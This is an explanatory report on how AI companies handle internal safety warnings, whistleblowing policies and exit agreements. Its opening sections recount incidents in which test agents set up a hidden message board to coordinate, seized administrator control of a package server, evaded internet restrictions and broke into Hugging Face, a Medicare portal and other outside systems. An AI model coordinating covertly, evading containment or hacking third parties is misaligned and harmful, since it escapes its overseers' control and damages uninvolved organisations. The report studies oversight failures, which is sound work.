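The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case, because OpenAI published a day-by-day timeline in its technical report that August. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, in a sandbox with some safeguards switched off. The AI agents taking the test could reach Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. In mid-May, agents began leaving notes there as files for other agents, and the notes grew into a message board.

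Staff noticed parts of this several times:

| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | Agents kept using the board in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
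| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory | They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they had found, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to Artifactory | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

Agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, the day after testing resumed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

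OpenAI admits that when its responders dealt with the compromise in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating with one another. One team had seen the board in May and on-call staff had identified it in June, but the warning never reached the people deciding whether to restart the tests.

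The June decision was a different kind of failure, because the on-call staff knew about the message board and let the run continue. But a hacking test is supposed to produce alarming network traffic, and the board looks far more ominous now than it would have then. The staff also seem to have had no rule that coordination between agents was a reason to stop. OpenAI has since started to write one, with set triggers for escalation, named teams that must respond, and clear authority to pause or end a run. It explained that this kind of behaviour did not fit neatly into either its safety or its security categories, so a security engineer could reasonably have treated it as someone else's responsibility.

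IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasizes incident response. But better incident response would not have removed the underlying cause. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting flaws in their environment. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that, after earlier tests, OpenAI was warned that its training methods could lead to a model breaking out and hacking others. If that report is right, someone had raised the general danger before the specific alerts arrived, and leaders could have changed the training as well as the monitoring.

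Escalation also depends on staff having time to read the evidence. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters, according to The Decoder, that the company often ran several evaluations at once, and that these moved so fast and produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

### Later incidents in 2026

OpenAI claims that the monitoring it introduced after the breach would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The new arrangements faced a real test on 20 September, when an agent in a training run found a way around its internet restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff were confused about whether it should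 have stopped, and someone halted it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

Whether or not OpenAI's 30-minute rule covered this alert, the delay shows how an automatic safeguard can weaken a human one. Once people expect the system to stop unsafe runs, they may assume that any run it hasn't stopped is safe.

Once the incident reached OpenAI's leaders, the company paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools, and abandoned the model involved. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause began on 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The pause ended on 1 October.

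Incidents also raise the question of who must tell the people affected. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the same day it found evidence that its agents were involved. But when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident completely unacceptable.

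How bad this delay was depends on when OpenAI's staff found out. If they discovered the breach in September while going through old logs, the monitoring failed. If they knew in July, somebody either decided not to tell Australia or assumed that a colleague would. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI did not disclose another incident for weeks, in which agents had turned a German wiki into a message board. OpenAI is now working on a framework for disclosing such incidents. After the Hugging Face incident, it also promised to settle who decides whether to notify affected parties, which suggests that nobody clearly had that responsibility before.

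### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, broke its own policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

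OpenAI's timeline supports the claim that it missed signs. The best evidence for the stronger charge, that it ignored them, is the June decision, when on-call staff investigated the alert and chose to let the test continue. They may have made an honest mistake about what they were seeing. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, but according to OpenAI's timeline, an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to make the connection.

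The complaint also blames OpenAI's internal culture. A culture that puts growth ahead of safety could discourage staff from speaking up, since managers would not want to hear an engineer ask to stop a test. Proving that this happened would take evidence of who raised concerns and how their managers responded. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, so it seems to be looking for more evidence.

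OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had found. It pointed out that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and notified the organisations affected. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also reports the state's complaint that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Both accounts could be true, since a company can publish a lot about one incident while disclosing little about dozens of others.

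### When companies held back

Companies have sometimes delayed or cancelled models, but there is little public evidence that staff warnings were the reason. OpenAI's pauses in the summer and in September both followed incidents. The Standard reported that OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September because the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions. Employees presumably found these faults in testing and reported them, so ordinary escalation appears to have worked. OpenAI has not said whether anyone had to argue for the cancellation, or whether the decision was easy because an unreliable model would also have sold badly.

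Anthropic's delay was more disruptive to its research plans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted this. Mills had reported on staff fears about unreleased models earlier that month. Such fears may have influenced Amodei, or he may have reached the same view independently, and the timing alone doesn't show which.

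The best evidence that an internal objection delayed a model is still Zico Kolter's testimony about the two formal requests from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. But it is unknown whether the committee was responding to an employee's concerns or to its own reading of the test results.

### The warnings nobody hears about

These cases make internal warnings look less effective than they probably are. If an engineer tells her manager that a test is broken and the manager fixes it, no one has a reason to leak the story or sue, so the public doesn't hear about it. The failures that became public are also unusual, because most of them ended in serious harm, a resignation or a lawsuit. If leaders wrongly dismiss a warning but luckily no harm follows, the public is as unlikely to learn of it as of a warning they handled well.

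The record is also skewed towards OpenAI. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during tests before release. OpenAI's missed alerts are easy to list because it published a 37-page account of them. A company that published less about a similar failure would look better, so counting public failures is a poor way to compare companies and could punish the most open ones.

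OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control could provide a fairer sample. For each one, the company could publish when an employee or a monitor first noticed the problem, how long word took to reach someone who could stop the run, and what that person decided. This would include the cases where staff caught the problem early and stopped it.

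## How a formal internal report is made and investigated

When ordinary escalation fails, staff can file a formal report with people whose job is to investigate it. OpenAI (2024) was the first frontier company to publish its rules for these reports, in a three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* that followed a public row over its exit agreements. Anthropic published its *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy* in December 2025. OpenAI rewrote its policy in January 2026 and Anthropic revised its own a month later, so much of the published criticism describes rules that no longer apply.

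### Misconduct and safety concerns at OpenAI

The current policy from OpenAI (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, as well as former employees where EU law requires it. People making a report need only a reasonable belief that something is wrong, so OpenAI's promise of protection from retaliation still applies if they make an honest mistake.

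OpenAI divides reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct includes fraud, harassment, security breaches and intentional violations of AI safety policies. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Only reports of misconduct lead to a formal investigation.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the report to a team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security or Security Legal. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke the law or a policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and agrees on the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager". The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days unless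 there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases, including those about retaliation, OpenAI may contact that person again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

For a safety concern, Compliance instead consults relevant experts and reviews whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may conclude that they are and leave the decision alone, or it may take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI promises to tell the reporter when the review ends, but the two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the rules for misconduct.

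OpenAI has some reason to treat safety concerns differently, because many are disagreements about how much risk to accept, and an investigator looking for a culprit would not settle those. But the review is much better at catching uninformed decisions than bad ones. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the leaders who decided not to call the police had the authority to decide and presumably knew what the user had written, so a review under the 2026 policy would probably have found nothing wrong.

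The Hugging Face case would have suited the review better, because the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board. Anyone who had seen the board in May could have reported it, and Compliance could have passed the information on. But Compliance would have had to act quickly, because cyber tests resumed two days after responders found the compromised server. If someone had filed a misconduct report the day the server was found, OpenAI could have acknowledged it as late as the day testing restarted and still met its target.

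Staff may also struggle to tell which kind of report they are making. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but an intentional violation of an AI safety policy as misconduct. In the earlier example of a skipped test, the engineer would be raising a safety concern if her colleague had forgotten the test, but reporting misconduct if the colleague had skipped it to meet a launch date. She has no way of knowing which happened, and the company would have to investigate to find out. Her best option is probably to report possible misconduct, since OpenAI invites staff to do this even when they are unsure the behaviour qualifies.

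OpenAI also asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, reasoned soundly and debated it properly. If so, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This may spare Compliance many complaints from staff who only disagree with a decision. It could also discourage a worried employee from reporting a real problem, because well-meaning people can reason soundly from a faulty test and still make a bad decision.

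### Whether OpenAI's lawyers still run the channel

Under OpenAI's 2024 policy, staff could take concerns to a manager, HR or the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service introduced that April. They could also write to the legal team, which had its own address for concerns and answered questions about the policy. Transformer and AIWI both criticised the legal team's role as a conflict of interest.

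Compliance now manages the Integrity Line, tracks each concern and oversees the reviews. Legal is one of several teams that staff can approach about misconduct. The original criticism is therefore out of date, but lawyers are still involved. OpenAI's (2026) announcement of the new policy lists Legal among the teams that handle reports of legal or policy violations, and Security Legal can lead an investigation.

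OpenAI has not published whom the Compliance team reports to. In many companies, compliance reports to the general counsel, and if that is true at OpenAI, the change is smaller than it looks. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls Compliance's independence ambiguous. It also notes that OpenAI has not ruled out invoking attorney-client privilege, which keeps a company's communications with its lawyers out of court. If OpenAI did invoke it, an employee who later sued for retaliation might be unable to see what the company had said about the report.

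AIWI nevertheless considers the new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier company's. It found that OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI had sent OpenAI the recommendations beforehand, but OpenAI said it was already revising the policy by then, so it is unclear how much AIWI influenced the result.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

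Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that Anthropic handles other misconduct and lawbreaking under separate, unpublished policies. Anthropic wrote the published policy for employees and board members, but the policy also appears to let research partners and evaluation organisations report.

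Reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside vendor. Under the December version, reports about the RSO's conduct went to Anthropic's president. Under the current policy, a reporter may choose another senior leader instead of the RSO. This would help the engineer if the RSO had personally approved the launch, since she would no longer have to go straight to a director. But the other leader would still be a close colleague of the RSO and might have backed the same launch.

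The February revision also lets staff ask informally whether something might breach the RSP, which is useful now that the RSP contains fewer fixed commitments. But an informal conversation does not trigger an investigation. An engineer who mentions a missing test to the RSO over lunch may think she has reported it when the RSO took it as a question. If she wants an investigation, she should make clear, preferably in writing, that she is making a report.

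Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on all reports, which makes it harder for an executive to dismiss one quietly. This is a firmer commitment than OpenAI's policy, under which serious misconduct "may" reach the board's Audit Committee, although OpenAI's board should receive some updates anyway because SB 53 requires them quarterly for the reports it covers. Quarterly updates could still come too late, since a company can train and release a model within three months, and directors who read only a summary depend on whoever wrote it.

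Anthropic promises less to the person who makes a report. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices, gave Anthropic's policy scores of zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, reporting back within three months and offering a right to appeal.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, contractors and others who provide services | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners |
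| About what | Misconduct and any AI safety concern | Breaches of the RSP |
| To whom | Compliance or the anonymous Integrity Line; for misconduct, also a manager, HR, Legal or Security | The RSO, another senior leader or an anonymous line |
| Who handles it | An investigation team for misconduct; Compliance and experts for safety concerns | The RSO, unless the reporter chose another leader |
| What the board hears | Serious misconduct and some safety concerns, at the discretion of staff | Quarterly updates on all reports |
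| What the reporter hears | For misconduct, an acknowledgement in two business days and an update in 30 days; for safety concerns, notice that the review has ended | No set deadline |

Which company's policy is better depends on the concern. An engineer who can point to a broken commitment in the RSP has a good case at Anthropic, where the report will at least appear in an update to the board. OpenAI's published policy clearly covers concerns about a danger that breaks no rule, and Anthropic's does not, although Anthropic has told the Future of Life Institute that its internal policies do.

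### What the other companies disclose

Google publishes a code of conduct that lists reporting channels and bans retaliation, but it keeps its detailed whistleblowing policies internal, so outsiders cannot check what they contain. In its late 2025 answers to the Institute, Google DeepMind described terms more generous than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the reporter may go to the company's leaders or to a regulator. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, cited Google's openness about its policy as an example of progress, according to Fortune (2025).

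Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that only its personnel can read. In 2026, Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a separate process for reporting breaches of its safety framework and catastrophic risks. Staff will be able to report anonymously, but every report will ultimately go to Meta's internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer would therefore receive any report about a dangerous launch they had approved.

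xAI's policy is also private, and its own description of it is discouraging. Of the five kinds of concern in the Future of Life Institute survey, xAI said that its policy explicitly covered only violations of law. It allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, set no deadlines and listed no specific forms of retaliation that it prohibits. Staff could report to a manager, HR, the general counsel or an outside authority.

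Among the Chinese companies, neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai has published a reporting policy. Alibaba's code of ethics tells staff to report violations to a compliance officer and promises no retaliation. In 2021, however, Alibaba dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. The company said she had spread false information. It also dismissed ten others who had publicised the case internally. China's AI rules require companies to report certain incidents to the authorities, but this does not give engineers a safe way to report their employers.

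### The Future of Life Institute's scores

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Google 4.9 out of 10 for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7. Meta got 2.2, xAI 1.0, Alibaba 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. These scores predate OpenAI's rewrite and Anthropic's publication of its policy. The July 2026 edition covers both current policies:

| Group of criteria, July 2026 | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
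|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who can use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **5.7** | **5.6** | **5.4** | **4.7** | **1.0** |

Alibaba and the French company Mistral got 0.5 in July, and DeepSeek and Z.ai again got zero.

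The Institute uses 29 criteria, most of them taken from the EU's whistleblowing directive, ISO 37002 (an international standard for internal whistleblowing systems) and International Chamber of Commerce guidelines. It added some on AI, such as whether a company protects people who report that it deceived outside evaluators. OpenAI lost points there, and its policy did not explicitly cover misleading statements about its AI's capabilities. The oversight criteria include training, record-keeping, outside certification and measuring whether the system works. Every company but Meta scored zero on all of them, and Meta scored only for training.

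The Institute gives a criterion zero if it has no information about it, so companies can raise their scores by answering the survey. Meta was the only American company that did not answer in 2025. It answered in 2026 and its score more than doubled, even though the AI process it described was still under development.

The scores of the top three companies are too close to rank them. The Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it and the November edition had given OpenAI full marks. The overall score is the average of the five group scores, so full marks on this criterion would lift OpenAI from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google. Google's score rose by 0.7 between the two editions even though Google had told the Institute that nothing had changed, so the scorers must have judged much the same evidence differently. They also gave Google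 zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, although Google had said it does this.

Differences of less than a point therefore mean little, but the gap between the leaders and xAI is too large to explain this way. As an example of a good score, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave the ISO standard itself 8.35, compared with 3.56 for OpenAI's old policy.

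### Does anyone publish the results?

A well-written policy is little use if staff don't trust it or nobody follows it. In July 2025, AIWI started a campaign called Publish Your Policies, with the support of more than 35 organisations and experts, to make companies show both their rules and their results. Its open call, AIWI's *AI Companies*, describes levels of transparency:

- **Level 0:** The company states that it has a policy, promises not to retaliate and gives contact details.
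- **Level 1:** It publishes the policy in enough detail for outsiders to see whom it protects, who investigates and how long they have.
- **Level 2:** It also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many of the people who made them later left.

In December 2025, AIWI counted only two of six companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, as having published their policies, although Anthropic had published only part of its rules. No frontier company is at Level 2. Anthropic has come closest, since it once informally shared some information about the use of its channel during a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy with METR, a model evaluation organisation. It has also committed to monitoring compliance with its reporting policy through internal and external reviews, but it does not regularly publish figures.

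It would not be hard for AI companies to publish whistleblowing statistics. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% did so. The numbers would need explanation, because a company with no reports may have no problems or may have staff who are afraid to use the channel. If there were only one or two safety reports a year, publishing details could also expose the people who made them. A company could avoid this by grouping outcomes or combining several years, and it could also publish an anonymous staff survey. The Institute's benchmark is that at least 70% of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear.

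AIWI's research among insiders suggests that many companies would do badly on such a survey. One insider told AIWI that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable, and another expected subtle consequences for using them. A former insider said that managers were automatically told when someone took whistleblowing training. These accounts may not be typical, since they are anonymous and AIWI is campaigning for change. However, a company with better survey results could easily publish them.

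Not every company has welcomed the campaign. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter. He did not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

### The limits of anonymity

OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify someone who reports anonymously through the Integrity Line. It can exchange messages with the reporter through the line without learning who they are. However, details in the report itself can still identify the reporter.

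Suppose a team lead decides to launch an internal agent without a required test, and only four other people know. If one of them reports it anonymously, the team lead has a one in four chance of guessing who it was with no other information.

The team lead will usually know more. If one of the four argued against the launch, the team lead might think her five times as likely to have made the report as any of the others. The chance that she made it is then five in eight, or about 63%. If the report also quotes a message that only she and one other person received, the chance rises to five in six, or about 83%. The team lead may also be wrong and suspect someone who reported nothing.

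An investigation can make it even easier to work out who made the report. Investigators need details they can check, and each answer the reporter gives may rule out another colleague. They may also interview all four people, and the reporter must then either admit to making the report or pretend not to know about it.

She could protect herself by relying on evidence that more people can see. If the launch record also shows that the test is missing, and 300 engineers can read it, any of them could have written a report that cites only the record. But the record doesn't show that the team lead skipped the test on purpose. At OpenAI, the safer report might therefore get only a safety review, while the riskier one would have a better chance of an investigation.

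Investigators can help hide who made a report by examining ten launches instead of one, so that the team can't tell which one prompted the inquiry. A company can also forbid its staff to try to identify the reporter. OpenAI's 2024 policy explicitly forbade this, but the main text of its 2026 policy does not. In the EU, OpenAI now promises not to disclose information from which a reporter's identity could be deduced, unless the reporter consents or the law requires it. It could easily extend that promise to reporters outside the EU.

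Staff also have to trust the people who receive the report. At OpenAI, Security can investigate misconduct, which includes leaking to the media. Insiders have described a version of ChatGPT that traces leaks, and someone could use it to identify the author of an anonymous report. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI has done this, but an explicit ban would reassure staff.

Staying anonymous can make retaliation harder to prove. If the reporter later loses her job, the company can say that it didn't know she had reported anything. She may want to keep private proof of when she made the report, without taking confidential documents home.

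### When management investigates itself

All of these channels belong to the companies whose decisions staff are questioning. This is less of a problem when the concern is a junior team's mistake, such as skipping a test. The executives probably don't want the test skipped either, and they can have it run the same day, while an outsider would need time to learn how the company works. OpenAI similarly says that safety concerns take a lot of context to resolve.

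The problem is much worse when an employee reports a concern about a decision by the chief executive. A compliance officer may be willing to find that a manager harassed someone, but is unlikely to rule that the chief executive accepted too much risk. OpenAI's review avoids this difficulty by examining whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The chief executive is the right person under the company's rules, so the review may never consider whether the decision was reckless.

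OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all told the Future of Life Institute that their whistleblowing functions could investigate senior management and bring in outside experts without approval. But when the institute's survey asked how these functions got technical expertise, OpenAI did not select the option describing a budget for outside AI experts that doesn't need management's approval. If investigators have to ask management for the money, the right to hire experts gives them little independence.

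AIWI warns staff that internal reporting may be risky, citing a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. About three quarters of the people who received the commission's whistleblower awards had also reported internally first, so part of the 95% reflects how common internal reporting is. A company also cannot easily retaliate against someone if it doesn't know they have reported anything. The figures support AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before reporting something serious, but they don't show that most people who report internally face retaliation.

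One remedy is an outside ombudsman. The Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta full marks for having an "ombudsperson channel", which it defines as one run by an outside provider. But a vendor that only passes reports to the company's own investigators does not judge how they handle those reports. A real ombudsman would question staff, examine records and reach an independent conclusion. They could also combine similar concerns from several people so that no one person stood out. They would need access to confidential systems and help from people who understand frontier models, and they might be lenient with a company that could decline to renew their contract. A fixed term, with the board in charge of hiring and dismissal, would reduce that pressure.

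OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report directly to a board member or committee, but its published policy lists neither as a way to raise a concern. Under that policy, a safety concern reaches the Safety and Security Committee only if Compliance or someone else decides to escalate it. An employee who thinks Compliance closed her case too soon has no stated right to appeal.

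If every concern went to the SSC, its part-time members would have more than they could read and would probably send most of it back to Compliance. They could instead hear appeals when someone alleges serious danger or a senior executive made the decision. To decide these appeals, they would need the original report as well as Compliance's summary, someone independent of management to check the facts, and the power to keep a model out of use in the meantime.

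## Contracts that silence staff: confidentiality, non-disparagement and equity

Employees who give up on internal channels, or leave the company, are still bound by the contracts they signed. Four kinds of terms matter most. Suppose the engineer who found the skipped test resigns over it. An NDA stops her from telling anyone that the test was missing, because she learned this at work. A non-disparagement clause stops her from calling the company careless, even if she relies only on published facts. A secrecy term stops her from revealing that she signed either, so people may assume she has no complaints. And if the company controls her shares, she could lose most of what she owns by refusing to sign.

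The terms are much more restrictive together than separately. Without the secrecy term, an employee could at least say that a contract prevented her from commenting, which would be a kind of warning. Without the threat to her shares, she could refuse to sign. NDAs alone are common, and the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* notes that most private employers in the United States use them.

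### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI used all four terms until May 2024, when *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed its exit agreement. The agreement barred former staff from ever criticising the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke its terms could lose all their vested equity.

When staff joined OpenAI, they signed papers that required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested units. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past disputes, so few people worried about it. Staff learned only when they resigned that OpenAI's version also contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause.

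In practice, some departing employees had far less than 60 days. Vox, which had published Piper's article, obtained hundreds of pages of documents and found two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

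A third employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him that he would be unable to sell them. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock market, so staff could usually sell only in tender offers, which were occasional sales that the company organised. An employee shut out of these would still own the units but might wait years to get any money for them, and OpenAI could truthfully say that it had not taken anything away. Its incorporation documents gave it complete discretion over who could take part in the sales and let it reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero.

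The penalties for speaking after signing were also open-ended. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from shortly after the revelations, quotes a term that made departing employees liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke the agreement. The post also read a ban on interfering with OpenAI's investors and suppliers as covering almost anything that hurt the business, but Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed, thought it only stopped people from stealing business relationships.

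Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He estimated that this would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth, according to Engadget's *Sam Altman is ‘embarrassed’ that OpenAI threatened to revoke equity* (2024). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the amount at nearly $2 million. OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed. That promise should have covered him, but he had no way of knowing this when he refused.

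### What Altman said he knew

On 18 May, the day after Piper's article appeared, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision in the exit papers, and that he had not known about it and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

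The signatures make these explanations harder to accept. Kwon had signed a letter telling departing employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their units. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation documents, which contained the same condition and gave OpenAI power over share sales. When Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

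Altman may not have read the documents closely, since chief executives sign many papers that lawyers prepare. His signature is better evidence that he was responsible for the clauses than that he knew about them. But others at OpenAI clearly knew what the clauses could do, because they were using them that spring to persuade departing employees to sign. One of them assured an employee that the company was "just doing things by the book".

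### How OpenAI released former staff

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing clauses, except mutual ones, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

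The release caused confusion. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 wanted to say publicly that they had received the email, but realised that the secrecy term still seemed to forbid any mention of the agreement and had to ask OpenAI's HR department for permission. Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI and become head of research at the evaluation organisation METR, was unsure whether her email had any legal force, because the original agreement required both parties to sign any change.

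Outsiders also struggled to tell how many people were free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, and found only five who had publicly confirmed their release. Some of the 500 later worked in government AI institutes or tested OpenAI's models from outside. The post asked former staff to say if they were free, so that readers would notice who stayed silent.

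Piper thought that OpenAI had kept its word. She replied to the post that she had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release, and that all of them had since told her they had been released. OpenAI had not reliably emailed people who signed before 2019, but it had released those she knew of who asked. She added that most people don't want to announce their release publicly, so outsiders could infer very little from five confirmations.

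### Anthropic's agreements

In July 2024, a critic wrote publicly that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a lot of money to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. He said it had put standard non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had been removing them since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission.

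McCandlish promised that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people raising safety concerns. He also said that some of the old agreements had been "unclear" about whether staff could reveal them. A former employee objected that his agreement had been clear and had explicitly forbidden him to mention it. Anthropic then said it did not deny offering confidential agreements, and repeated that everyone could now talk about theirs. It said it would still honour mutual obligations.

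Anthropic's promise covers only safety concerns. A former employee who wants to criticise its lobbying or its treatment of staff would have to decide whether the criticism counts as one, and Anthropic might disagree. At least one former employee got a full release from his agreement, so it makes sense for others to ask for the same. Anthropic told the public about the problem only after the critic did, although by then it had been changing its contracts for a month.

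Still, employees leaving Anthropic had much less at stake. Severance is normally extra money for people a company dismisses or lays off, and they can turn it down and keep everything they have already earned.

### The price of refusing

Imagine an engineer who leaves an AI company with $2 million in vested shares, about as much as Kokotajlo had at stake, and a salary of $400,000. The company asks her to sign a lifelong non-disparagement clause. How much it costs her to refuse depends on the terms:

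| Terms | What she loses by refusing | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The company cancels her vested shares | All of their value | $2,000,000 |
| The company shuts her out of share sales | Half of their value to her | $1,000,000 |
| The company can cancel her shares but has never done this to anyone | A 10% risk of losing them all | $200,000 on average |
| The company offers three months' severance pay for signing | The severance pay | $100,000 |
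| Her shares do not depend on signing, and the company offers nothing | Nothing | $0 |

For the share sales, the table assumes that she sees a three in four chance of ever being able to sell, perhaps when the company goes public, and that the wait makes the money worth a third less to her. Together, these assumptions halve the value of the shares to her (3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2).

OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity, but the third row shows why that did not help leavers much. Even a small chance of losing $2 million costs this engineer twice as much, on average, as giving up the severance. The average understates the problem if the shares are nearly all she has, because few people would accept a one in ten chance of losing their home to criticise a former employer.

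An employee who has already sold her shares has much less to fear. Barnes had sold all her shares the year before the revelations, and said the risk of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. Many employees who leave today would have more to lose, since OpenAI's stock compensation averages about $1.5 million per employee, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Antena 3's *Ce salarii au angajații OpenAI*.

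### What the contracts allow now

The Information confirmed in 2026 that OpenAI no longer makes departing staff choose between keeping their vested equity and being free to criticise the company. Staff have also criticised OpenAI while still working there. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. He was later one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

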